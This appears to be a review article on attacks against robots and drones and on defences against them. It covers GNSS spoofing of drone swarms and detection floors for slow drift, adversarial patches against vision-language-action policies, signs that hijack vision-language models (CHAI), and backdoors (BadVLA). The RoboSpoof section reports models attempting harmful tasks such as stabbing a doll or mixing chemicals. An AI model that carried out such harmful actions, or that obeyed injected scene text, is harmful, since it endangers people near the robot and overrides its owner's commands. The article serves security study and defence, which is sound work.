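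This does not necessarily conflict with the simulations by Khazraei and colleagues, in which two standard tests missed a drift of 5 centimetres per second, because the two studies used different filters, noise and tests. The theory predicts only that the evidence fades as the drift slows, as it did here. At 0.5 centimetres per second and below, the monitor caught one attack in ten. It also raised a false alarm on one of ten normal flights, but with so few flights, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

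### How slow an attack can an anchor reveal?

One drone that can check its position against a known fixed point, such as a radio beacon or a landmark its camera recognises, is enough to reveal a shift of the whole swarm.

Anchors have errors of their own. A camera's match to its landmarks can drift slowly, and the detector has to tolerate that drift. Let $\gamma$ be the fastest rate at which the anchor can drift, $v$ the speed at which the attacker moves the false position, $t_s$ the time at which the attack starts, and $T$ the length of the flight. Without an attack, the anchor and the satellite position can differ by up to $\gamma T$ at the end of the flight, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high. In the worst case for the defender, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and cancels part of it. The difference at the end is then $v(T - t_s) - \gamma T$, and it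 exceeds the threshold only if

$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

Park and Yoo call this the detection floor. The factor of 2 appears because drift both raises the threshold and hides part of the attack. In their main setting, the flight lasts 80 seconds and the attack starts after 20, so the floor is $2.67\gamma$. With an anchor that drifts by 1 centimetre per second, an attack just below the floor moves the swarm 1.6 metres in the remaining minute. Multiplying the floor by the time left after the attack starts gives $2\gamma T$, so the undetected distance depends on how far the anchor could drift during the whole flight, not on when the attack starts. At the same drift rate, it would be 12 metres on a ten-minute flight.

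The formula leaves out random noise in the anchor. When Park and Yoo varied the drift in simulation, with half a metre of noise in each anchor reading, the measured floor was about $2.66\gamma + 1.3$ centimetres per second. The slope agrees well with the formula, but it comes from only five drift rates and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 3.23. The 1.3 centimetres per second is the floor for an anchor that does not drift, such as a fixed beacon, under the same noise.

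The floor applies to attacks of constant speed and to a detector that only compares the difference with a threshold. An attack that moved mostly late took 33 seconds to detect instead of six. A detector that also looks at timing can do better, because ordinary drift builds up smoothly from the start, while an attack adds a sudden change of slope when it begins. Park and Yoo fitted both at once and estimated when the attack began to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average, provided they had about ten seconds of data from before it. Their method can't separate the two if the attack starts together with the drift and has the same shape, because there is then no change of slope to find.

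According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home, so they have no second position source to check it against. A camera can provide one, but only where there are landmarks to recognise. In the swarm simulations, the camera's error stayed near 6 centimetres within about four metres of the covered area's centre and grew sharply beyond that.

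### False satellites are too close

Real attacks can only approximate a shift that is identical for every receiver. The closest is GNSS-WASP, which Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) built and tested with radio hardware. It uses several synchronised transmitters, one for each satellite it imitates, to shift the computed positions of all receivers in an area without tracking any of them. One kilometre from the point where the attack is most accurate, the computed distance between two receivers was wrong by 0.97 metres on average.

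A distance check could detect that error, but the attacker can reduce the error by keeping the most accurate point on the swarm. In November, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) therefore looked for evidence in the signals that the receivers use to compute their positions.

The evidence comes from distance. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches all the drones from almost exactly the same direction. A transmitter five kilometres away lies in directions that differ by about one degree across a swarm 90 metres wide. Its signal also has further to travel to drones at the edge. By Pythagoras, if a drone is $q$ metres to the side of the swarm's centre and the transmitter is $d$ metres away, the extra path is

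$$\sqrt{d^2 + q^2} - d \approx \frac{q^2}{2d}$$

For a drone 45 metres from the centre, this is 20 centimetres for the transmitter and 0.05 millimetres for the satellite. The attacker can delay a transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so it can't remove the differences between them.

Twenty centimetres is less than the 30-centimetre noise in one timing measurement, so the test combines measurements from 16 drones and up to eight satellites over ten seconds. It also has to allow for the unknown error in each receiver's clock, which affects the measurements from all satellites equally and so hides any pattern those measurements share. In simulation, a stationary swarm detected every attack when the clock errors were known exactly, but 41% or 76% of attacks when they were unknown, depending on where the satellites were at that time of day.

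Doppler measurements, which show how fast each receiver moves toward or away from a transmitter, can make up for the loss. If the transmitters fly along with a swarm in straight flight, the drones all have the same speed relative to them, so Doppler adds nothing. When the formation turns, drones on opposite sides move in different directions, and because the transmitters are close, they affect each drone's Doppler reading differently.

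| Flight of a 90-metre swarm | Ten-second windows with an alarm, transmitters at 5 km | Distance at which the test misses half the windows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 13–60% | 3.4–5.6 km |
| Turning at 5° per second, ordinary receiver | 47–86% | 5.4–7.0 km |
| Turning at 5° per second, precise Doppler receiver | 100% | 27–43 km |

The ranges cover two times of day. The countermeasure that Tibaldo and colleagues proposed, which checks known distances between receivers, raised an alarm in at most 5% of windows on the same simulated data. All the tests had a false-alarm rate of one window in 512, or about one every 85 minutes.

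If the noise is independent from one window to the next, a detection rate of 13% per window gives about a 98% chance of at least one alarm in five minutes, compared with 6% without an attack. But real receiver errors can persist for seconds. When the noise persisted for two seconds or more, detection in straight flight fell to between 0 and 12%, because the errors resembled the pattern that a close transmitter leaves. The test still caught every attack when the swarm turned and used a precise receiver. Park and Yoo therefore recommend that a swarm turn while it tests.

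Attacking slowly does little to avoid detection here, because the evidence depends on how far away the transmitters are, not on how far they have moved the swarm. In one simulation, the false position moved at one metre per second, and a turning swarm with precise receivers raised the alarm after 1.5 seconds. The attacker can avoid detection by moving the transmitters further away, but the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width. The attacker can also use an antenna array on the ground that reproduces the satellite signals in a single horizontal plane. The test detected this array every time if the drones' heights differed by a metre either way, but never if they all flew at the same height.

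Both swarm studies are simulations. Park and Yoo transmitted no signals and flew no aircraft. How long errors persist in small receivers still needs to be measured, because that determines whether straight flight is enough.

### When camera and LiDAR agree on something false

Robots that carry both a camera and a LiDAR can check whether the two detect the same objects. This works well against simple attacks. If an attacker projects an image of a pedestrian onto a wall, the LiDAR still measures a flat wall. Similarly, the camera image still shows an empty road when a laser adds false points to the LiDAR data.

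The check can miss an attack because the sensors measure different things. A single camera gives an object's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at 18 metres appears as wide in the image as one 2 metres wide at 20 metres. If an attacker adds false LiDAR points in the direction of a real car, the camera image still shows a car in that direction and gives only weak evidence of its distance. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that false points placed this way can deceive systems that combine the two sensors.

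In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed the shape of a physical object so that recognition software failed to detect it in both the camera image and the LiDAR data. Shape affects both kinds of data, so one object can exploit weaknesses in both models. This is model evasion, since neither sensor gives a false reading. Comparing the two models' outputs doesn't expose the attack, because both show a clear road.

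Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor detects an object, an attacker can stop it by fooling only one of them. Requiring both sensors to detect an object before braking lets an attacker cause a collision by hiding the object from just one. Rain, glass and low sun can also make the sensors disagree, so both rules cause some errors even without an attack.

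### A secret shake in the commands

All the checks so far compare measurements that an attacker may be able to predict. An active test adds something unpredictable and looks for its effect. In dynamic watermarking, the robot adds a small random signal, known only to the defender, to its own commands. Mo and Sinopoli proposed the idea in 2009 to catch replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds the controller old recordings of normal readings. Those recordings contain the response to an old random signal, so they don't match the current one.

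Consider a wheeled robot that measures its speed ten times a second. Let $u_k$ be the speed it intends at step $k$, $e_k$ the secret addition and $n_k$ the sensor noise, so that a true reading is $y_k = u_k + e_k + n_k$. The defender computes

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k\,(y_k - u_k)$$

$c$ settles at the watermark's variance, $\sigma_e^2$, if the readings are true, and at zero if an attacker made them up without knowing $e_k$. To separate the two by five standard deviations, the defender needs about $n = (5\sigma/\sigma_e)^2$ readings, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres per second and $\sigma_e$ is 0.01, that is 2,500 readings, or just over four minutes. Raising $\sigma_e$ to 0.05 reduces this to 100 readings, or ten seconds.

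The stronger watermark also moves the robot more. A random change of 0.05 metres per second shifts it by about 5 millimetres per step. If the controller corrects only 10% of any displacement at each step, the robot strays from its intended path with a standard deviation of about 11 millimetres, compared with 2 millimetres for the weaker watermark. A delivery robot could tolerate that, but an arm fitting small parts probably could not. The extra movement also uses energy and wears the motors.

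The test works only if the sensor is precise enough to detect the movement. A satellite receiver with one metre of noise would need about 190,000 readings to detect an 11-millimetre wander, which would take more than five hours at ten readings a second.

A watermark also cannot detect an attack that adds an offset to the true reading, because the response to the watermark is still in the reading and $c$ comes out normal. GNSS-WASP would produce such readings without the attacker knowing the watermark. It shifts each receiver's position by nearly the same amount, so the computed position still follows the drone's real movements. By contrast, a single transmitter gives every receiver in range nearly the same position, so its operator would have to track the drone closely enough to reproduce the secret movements.

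Satchidanandan and Kumar (2017) add a second test, which checks the size of the remaining error. They prove, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, that an attacker who passes both tests indefinitely can add only a distortion whose average power is zero. This guarantee is strong but requires unlimited data. On a flight of a few minutes, a slow drift is as hard to catch with these tests as with any other test based on an average. The watermark also gives no protection against an intruder who can read the commands inside the robot, because those commands reveal it.

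### Sensors that ask a question

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a pulse and wait for its echo, so a robot can test them by varying the pulse instead of its own movement. In the simplest challenge-response test, which Shoukry and colleagues presented in 2015, the sensor sends no pulse at randomly chosen moments. No echo should arrive then, so any that does is false. A LiDAR that sends 10,000 pulses a second and withholds 1% of them runs 100 of these tests a second. It loses 1% of its measurements, but the test doesn't otherwise affect the robot's control.

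An attacker who transmits continuously fails this test almost at once. An attacker who waits for each real pulse before sending a false echo can pass, but can't make an object appear nearer than the attacker's own equipment, because light takes time to travel there and back. Making an object appear nearer requires predicting the next pulse, which random timing prevents.

If the attacker keeps transmitting but stops as soon as a pulse fails to arrive, the sensor must take a sample before the attacker reacts. Suppose the attacker's equipment takes 100 nanoseconds to react. A sensor that samples every ten nanoseconds records about ten false values in that time, while one that samples every microsecond will usually record none. Shin and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can evade the test this way. Cheap sensors are the most exposed because they sample slowly.

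Cameras, satellite receivers and inertial sensors don't normally send out signals, so they can't use this defence. It also doesn't expose misleading objects, because a specially shaped obstacle reflects every pulse the sensor sends and returns nothing when the sensor withholds one, just as an ordinary obstacle does.

### Signatures from the satellites

A satellite receiver can't challenge a satellite, but the satellite can send something a spoofer can't imitate. Europe's Galileo system has begun doing this in two stages.

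Galileo has operated a service called OSNMA since 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the European Union's space programme agency. OSNMA lets a receiver confirm that the data in the navigation message came from Galileo. It does not authenticate the signal's travel time, so an attacker who leaves the message unchanged but shifts its arrival time can still change the position the receiver computes.

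The Signal Authentication Service is meant to close this gap by encrypting the code that the receiver uses to measure arrival time. Galileo publishes encrypted copies of the code in advance, then the satellite broadcasts the code and the receiver records the signal. Hackaday's *Defeating Satellite Spoofing With Galileo’s Encryption* (2026) explains that Galileo releases the key only after this. The receiver then decrypts its copy and looks for a match in the recording. A spoofer would need the code before the key is released. European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* points out that the receiver doesn't need to store a confidential key, so an attacker who captures a drone and takes it apart won't find a secret key in it. Because the check happens after the signal arrives, the drone can confirm where it was a moment ago but can't steer directly by the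 authenticated reading.

On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions. The Norwegian site was hosting a week of deliberate jamming and spoofing. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, the service is due to be validated in 2027, before it becomes operational. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* also reports plans for Galileo to authenticate GPS navigation data.

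ESA expects the two services together to defeat "a wide range of spoofing attacks", but not necessarily all of them. An attacker can capture genuine signals and rebroadcast them, a technique called meaconing. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* lists it among the threats at the Norwegian tests. The message and the code in a rebroadcast signal are real, and only the timing is wrong. A receiver with a good clock may detect the extra delay, but authentication alone doesn't rule out meaconing.

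RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish study that found that strong jamming, a cruder attack than spoofing, can overcome and degrade OSNMA. When authentication fails, a robot can either ignore satellite positions, which lets anyone with a jammer deprive it of satellite navigation, or accept them without authentication, which lets an attacker jam first and then spoof.

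### After the alarm

An alarm alerts a robot to a problem but doesn't give the robot's position. A drone that responds by landing may come down on a road or where the attacker can seize it. To continue safely, the drone has to work out which sensor is wrong and estimate its true state without that sensor.

The detector that Guo and colleagues built for a small wheeled robot identifies which sensors are false as well as raising the alarm. It runs several estimators side by side, each relying on different sensors, and accepts the one that best explains the data. The differences between that estimate and the remaining sensors' readings show which of those sensors are false and by how much.

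Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, added the second step in a system called DeLorean, which continually saves recent states of the vehicle. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean looks for quantities that changed abnormally over the last few steps and stops using the sensors that measure them. It then uses a model of the vehicle and the last state saved before the attack to calculate what those sensors should now read, and combines the result with live data from the other sensors.

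Earlier recovery methods of this kind discarded every sensor. In one test, such a method landed a drone 15 metres from its destination after an attack on only two of its five types of sensor. In simulation, Dash and colleagues compared the share of missions that ended within ten metres of the target:

| Types of sensor under attack | Recovery that discards all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
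| 2 | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

On four real vehicles, the average success rate was 92.5%, with no crashes. The diagnosis also helps catch false alarms. In windy simulated flights without an attack, it reduced unnecessary recoveries from 15–20% of missions to 5%. These results are encouraging, but the team imitated the attacks in software and limited each one to a 200-metre stretch.

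Slow attacks are harder to recover from because the saved states may already be wrong when the attack is detected. In tests with constant false offsets, attacks on GPS alone went unnoticed for up to 15 to 18 seconds, so Dash and colleagues made the saved history slightly longer than that. Every mission under these attacks succeeded. But a drift that the detector misses for several minutes would corrupt the whole history, so the recovery would start from a false position. Since the vehicle's model also drifts, this kind of recovery only gives the vehicle time to land or leave the area under attack.

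Anchors allow recovery without a clean history. In the August study, Park and Yoo reconstructed the shape of the swarm from the measured distances between drones, then used the anchors to place that shape on the map. The distances alone don't determine where the shape is, which way it faces or whether it is mirrored. One anchor fixes its position, a second fixes its direction, and a third, out of line with the other two, rules out the mirror image.

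In simulated flights of eight drones, four with anchors, an attack shifted the drones' satellite-based positions by about 10 metres. The method recovered the true positions with a typical error of 0.33 metres for the anchored drones and 0.39 metres for the other four. Drones without anchors can therefore benefit from their neighbours' anchors.

An attacker may also corrupt some of the anchors. To withstand $f$ false anchors, the method needs at least $2f + 1$ in total, so that the true ones are in the majority, and at least $f + 3$, so that three true ones remain. In simulation, the error rose from 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors false to 2.27 metres with half of them false, because the true anchors were no longer in the majority.

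## How can a small change to an image mislead a learned robot policy?

An absolute anchor or a signed satellite message can help expose a false sensor reading, but neither helps when the camera records the scene accurately and the model misinterprets it. This kind of model evasion can work with very small changes because an attacker can alter more than a hundred thousand pixel values in a single image at once.

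### Many tiny changes that add up

Consider the simplest possible policy, which takes in an image and computes one output, such as how far to move a gripper to the right. It multiplies each brightness value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i$$

Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. To move the gripper further right, the attacker raises the values that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so every change pushes the output the same way. If all the weights have the same size $|w|$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon\,n\,|w|$. Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each value regardless of its weight. Most of its effects cancel, and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,|w|$. The aligned change is therefore stronger by a factor of

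$$\frac{\varepsilon\,n\,|w|}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,|w|} = \sqrt{n}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. An aligned change can therefore move the gripper about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. If random noise of one brightness level typically moved the gripper by 0.1 millimetres, an aligned change of one level would move it by about 39 millimetres, enough to miss a cup. The same arithmetic that helps the attacker here also makes a slow drift detectable when many readings are averaged.

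Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation for image classifiers in 2015. The factor of 388 is an upper limit, since it assumes every value matters equally. If only 1% of the values affected the output, the factor would be about 39.

A real policy behaves roughly like a weighted sum only for small changes around a given image. The weights change as the image does, so the direction of change that does the most harm at first may stop being harmful when the change is slightly larger. A robot also acts on a long series of images. If it moves slightly wrong, the next image shows its new position, and the policy may correct the error.

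### Three policies under noise and under attack

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, July 2026) compared the effects of random and aligned changes on three VLA policies. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of tomato sauce in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT goes from image to movement in a single pass, DeepThinkVLA first writes a short plan in words, and RD-VLA repeats an internal computation 12 times before it outputs a movement.

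The random noise was strong, with a standard deviation of 51 out of 255 brightness levels. The white-box change altered each value by at most 8 levels, which is hard to see. Each success rate below comes from 600 runs.

| Change to the images | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| Small change, computed in one step | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (computed on DeepThinkVLA) |
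| Small change, computed in ten steps | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Random noise reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance by 7.5 percentage points, but a change about six times smaller reduced it by 78. An engineer who tested the policy only with random noise would have concluded that it was robust.

The linear model fits this broad pattern, but two of the results don't match it. In a weighted sum, the most harmful direction is the same everywhere, so a change computed in ten steps should do no more harm than one computed in a single step. This was nearly true for DeepThinkVLA. For OpenVLA-OFT, the ten-step change was far more harmful, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to curvature, meaning that the most harmful direction shifts from step to step. The other exception is RD-VLA, which failed under random noise that should mostly have cancelled out in a linear model.

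Trinh and colleagues attribute RD-VLA's fragility to how the model encodes the image and to the result on which its repeated internal computation settles. They tested whether each repetition enlarges the error by running the policy with 4, 8 and 12 repetitions. If errors compounded at the rate they had estimated, going from 8 to 12 would have doubled the effect of a given image change on the robot's movement, but the effect grew by 0.5%. RD-VLA also failed every attacked run at all three settings, so the extra repetitions did not drive its fragility.

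Written reasoning did not clearly help either. Switching off DeepThinkVLA's plan made no detectable difference under noise. Making the plan name the wrong object lowered success by only about 8 points, which suggests the movements depend more on the image than on the plan. But the study tested only one policy of each kind, and the three policies also differ in size and training, so it can't establish how reasoning affects robustness in general.

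These policies are also sensitive to changes that involve no attacker. Starting the arm from an unfamiliar position lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 58 percentage points and RD-VLA's by 67.

The white-box change requires full knowledge of the policy and access to the image data before they reach the model. Trinh and colleagues present it as a measure of how sensitive the policies are, and do not claim that it would still work after being printed and photographed. They also tried an attack on OpenVLA-OFT that used no internal knowledge and could query the policy only 100 times. Under that attack, the policy's success rate was still 95.5%.

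### Patches that a camera can photograph

An attacker without access to the robot's image data can't adjust every pixel by a few levels, but can put a printed picture in view of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that misleads a model. It changes far fewer pixels than an edit to the whole image, but can change each one much more.

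In the linear model, if the weights are equal, a large change to a small patch can mislead the policy about as much as a slight change to the whole image. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 levels gives a total change of about 1.2 million levels. A patch that covers 5% of the image contains about 7,500 values, and changing each by 128 levels gives a total of nearly 1 million.

Patch size had a sharp effect in the simulations in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026). Patches covering up to 1% of the image had a modest effect on OpenVLA, an earlier relative of OpenVLA-OFT. At 2% the robot failed 77% of its runs, and at 5% it failed 99%.

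Earlier patches looked like coloured static, which a person in the room might notice and remove. Han and colleagues used an image generator to make theirs look like ordinary pictures. They tested both a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker, who sees only the movements the policy outputs.

| Failed runs in LIBERO, average of four groups of tasks | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
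| Ordinary picture in the same place | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Natural-looking patch, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| Natural-looking patch, white-box | 100% | 100% |

The second row serves as a control, which is needed to interpret any result of this kind. An ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points because it was an unfamiliar object in the scene. The black-box patch raised it by 46.5 points more than the picture did.

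Each black-box patch still took about 200,000 queries to design, which may explain why these attacks succeeded where Trinh and colleagues' 100 queries achieved almost nothing. An attacker who has a copy of the policy, or a similar one, can make that many queries in private. Han and colleagues also designed black-box patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then used them against versions trained for the simulated tasks. The robots failed 79.3% of runs. These runs took place in simulation, although the paper labels the results "physical".

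The patches also gave the attacker some control over how the robot failed. Han and colleagues chose a target movement, such as standing still, and counted how often the robot's actions matched it. OpenVLA's actions matched the target in 25% of steps without a patch, 67% with a black-box patch and 82% with a white-box one. The researchers did not try to steer the robot through a sequence of chosen movements, which is much harder than holding it still.

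A printed patch interrupted a real Franka arm as it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but the study does not report the number of trials and includes only this one task on hardware. Its claim that the patches look natural is based on image-quality scores, not tests with human observers.

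### A patch designed from the first few images

Many patch attacks assume that the attacker has already seen images from the whole run. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attacker who sees only the start of a run and designs one fixed patch for the rest of it.

Simulated runs in LIBERO can last 220 to 520 steps, depending on the task. With a patch that covered about 3.5% of the picture and was based on the first 30 images, OpenVLA failed 81% of runs on average. When the patch was based on only ten images, it failed 59%. These figures include runs that would have failed anyway, which made up nearly a quarter of all runs in Han and colleagues' tests.

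The effect varied with the task. A patch based on ten images caused 83% of runs to fail when the robot had to pick out a particular object, but only 33% when it had to distinguish identical objects by their position. Wang and colleagues explain that the position tasks involve short movements, so the robot can correct a small deviation before the task ends. In long tasks, the deviations accumulated and many runs timed out.

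They then printed an 18-centimetre patch, mounted it facing the camera above a real arm, and ran two tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%. Success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. Chance can't explain drops that large over this many runs. But they report no runs with an ordinary print of the same size, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar object, as it did in Han and colleagues' simulations.

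The attacker in this study still needs information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it gives most weight. An 18-centimetre square on a worktop is also easy for anyone nearby to see.

### False signals into the robot's camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera directly. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight sensor attacks against four VLA policies, six through the camera and two through the microphone that receives spoken instructions. The camera attacks used laser light, projected pictures, electromagnetic interference with the image data, and ultrasound. The ultrasonic attack, described earlier, blurs the image by misleading the camera's stabilisation.

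Most of these attacks count as sensor spoofing, since the camera delivers a false image. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the policy. Several of the attacks are not subtle. For example, a laser that saturates the sensor hides most of the scene.

Lu and colleagues first simulated the attacks and tested the policies on the LIBERO tasks. They then repeated the attacks on a real arm doing one task, picking up a block and placing it. The table compares two of the attacks. The figures from simulation are averages over the four groups of tasks, with each attack at its strongest setting.

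| Policy | No attack: simulated / real | Projected picture: simulated / real | Ultrasonic blur: simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% / 5 of 10 | 39% / 0 of 10 | 0% / 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% / 8 of 10 | 93% / 1 of 10 | 45% / 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 94% / 10 of 10 | 91% / 1 of 10 | 61% / 1 of 10 |
| π0-FAST | 86% / 10 of 10 | 84% / 0 of 10 | 68% / 0 of 10 |

In simulation, the newer policies performed well despite projected pictures. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the policies' use of several cameras, and suggest that some had memorised which movements go with which scene. Even the weakest simulated blur cut OpenVLA's success rate to 5%, but it hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT or π0.

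Lu and colleagues tested six camera attacks on four policies with a real arm, and in 19 of the 24 combinations the arm failed all ten runs. Under a projected picture, three of the four policies did far worse on the real arm than in simulation. Lu and colleagues describe the physical results as closely aligned with the simulation, which holds for OpenVLA. The real policies had learned the block task from only an hour of recordings, which may have left them more fragile, or the real light may have disturbed the image more than the simulated light did. The real success rates are also uncertain with only ten runs per combination, since a robot that truly succeeds 30% of the time will occasionally fail ten times in a row.

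In these failures, grippers opened and dropped what they held, arms struck objects or the table, and some arms picked up the wrong object.

In the microphone attacks, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in one simulated group with the instruction removed, because each scene there had only one task and the policy could infer it from the image. Its success rate fell to 10% where the same scene could call for different tasks. Adding a spoken instruction not to move brought its success rate close to zero in all four groups, while π0-FAST mostly continued with its task.

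Some of this weakness comes from training. After Lu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA partly on attacked images, its average success under medium-strength blur rose from almost zero to 44%, while its success on normal images fell by about three points.

Little of this evidence comes from real robots. All four studies used LIBERO's 40 simulated tasks, and three also used a real arm, on four tasks in total. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) records where researchers tested each attack it covers, including several recent ones tested only in simulation. Security is still poorly characterised for π0 and other policies that build up a movement by gradually refining random numbers, according to *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan et al., 2026).

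### Signs that a robot obeys

A patch works because the model misinterprets a pattern that means nothing to a person, but printed words can mislead a robot even though the model reads them correctly. Many robots now use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to decide what to do. The model receives commands from the robot's owner as text, but it can also read text in the camera image, and it has no reliable way to tell a command from a sign.

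The CHAI attack exploits this by placing a sign in the scene. The attacker knows the robot's task and can query its model, but doesn't know the model's weights. In one driving example, the sign causes a model to proceed when it would normally stop for people crossing the road. Both the wording and the look of the sign affect whether the attack works. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that CHAI also worked in the team's tests on a small robotic car inside a university building, in both good and bad lighting. The team had not yet run its planned tests in heavy rain.

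Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes a larger experiment from the Singapore University of Technology and Design in August 2026. Four researchers put printed sheets in front of a robot arm's camera in 5,670 trials with three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some sheets were ordinary signs, while others redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority or directly contradicted the owner's command. The sheets misled some models more easily than others, and some of the sheets that claimed authority or contradicted the command had high success rates.

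Text can mislead a robot even when it isn't an instruction. Some household robots use CLIP to find objects. CLIP is a model that represents pictures and words in the same numerical space, so that a photograph of a cup lies close to the word "cup". Printing "cup" on a box moves the image of the box closer to that word too. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tests this weakness on a simulated household robot that has to find and handle objects.

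The linear account explains little about this attack, because the attacker doesn't have to calculate thousands of aligned pixel changes. The same words on a sign could mislead many models, and the sign looks ordinary to a passer-by.

### Unsafe instructions and altered video

The most widely reported results of this kind are from the RoboSpoof trials, published in November 2026 by Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robots. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. According to Arab 48, the five tasks were to stab a doll that looked like a baby, put a power strip in water, pour water into a toaster, mix two dangerous chemicals, and pour a drink that was really bleach.

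Robocurve's researchers gave the unsafe instructions themselves, and they also altered the video. In one condition the models received the original images, in another the images were blurred as if by a dirty lens, and in the last an AI image editor disguised the danger. The doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the labels on the chemicals became drink labels. ASCII (2026), a Japanese technology site, gives the counts:

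| Video that the models received | Runs in which they attempted the unsafe task |
|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The rise from 81 to 291 is less surprising given what the model saw. In the doll task, the instruction was to stab the object on the table, and the altered video showed an apple instead of the doll. A person who saw only that video would probably have complied too. The result shows that a model needs accurate images to refuse reliably, but it is weak evidence about the model's judgement.

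The blurred images are more worrying, because they contained no false object. The models had no clear view of what they were about to stab or pour, and in most runs they went ahead anyway. Blur is also easier to produce than a convincing fake. An attacker needs access to the image data to replace a doll with an apple in live video, but only a moment near the robot to smear its lens. But Robocurve added its blur in software, so the trials don't show how well a real smear would work. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, notes that even the most cautious of the five models was not fully protected.

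The starting figure of 27% depends heavily on the set-up. In September, Robocurve ran similar trials with unaltered images, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. (The 97% in that title is a separate result.) Excluding the doll task, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 unsafe tasks, so an attacker could hardly have raised the rate. On the doll task, Claude refused all 20 times, while GPT-6 Astra never refused on safety grounds. Robocurve's trials used different tasks and models from RoboSpoof's. Arab 48 also suggests that the models in RoboSpoof were instructed not to do harm, which might explain some of the difference.

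In September, Claude completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted, and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97.

### Small changes to the model itself

Unlike the attacks described so far, which change only the model's input, a backdoor is a change to the model itself that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

The linear model shows why testing can miss this. If the attacker adds a small change $v_i$ to each weight, the output becomes

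$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,x_i$$

The second sum is the backdoor. With 150,528 weights, the attacker has many ways to choose changes that keep this sum close to zero for ordinary images and make it large only when the trigger is present. An owner who tests the policy on its usual tasks therefore sees the usual success rate. The trigger can be an everyday object or word because the attacker fits the model to it and doesn't have to find a pattern that already causes errors in an existing model.

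BadVLA (Zhou et al., 2025) extended backdoor attacks to vision-language-action (VLA) policies. An attacker may not need to tamper with the model that controls movement, because many robots combine separately trained models, such as a language model that plans and a policy that moves the arm. The policy receives a corrupted plan as an ordinary instruction.

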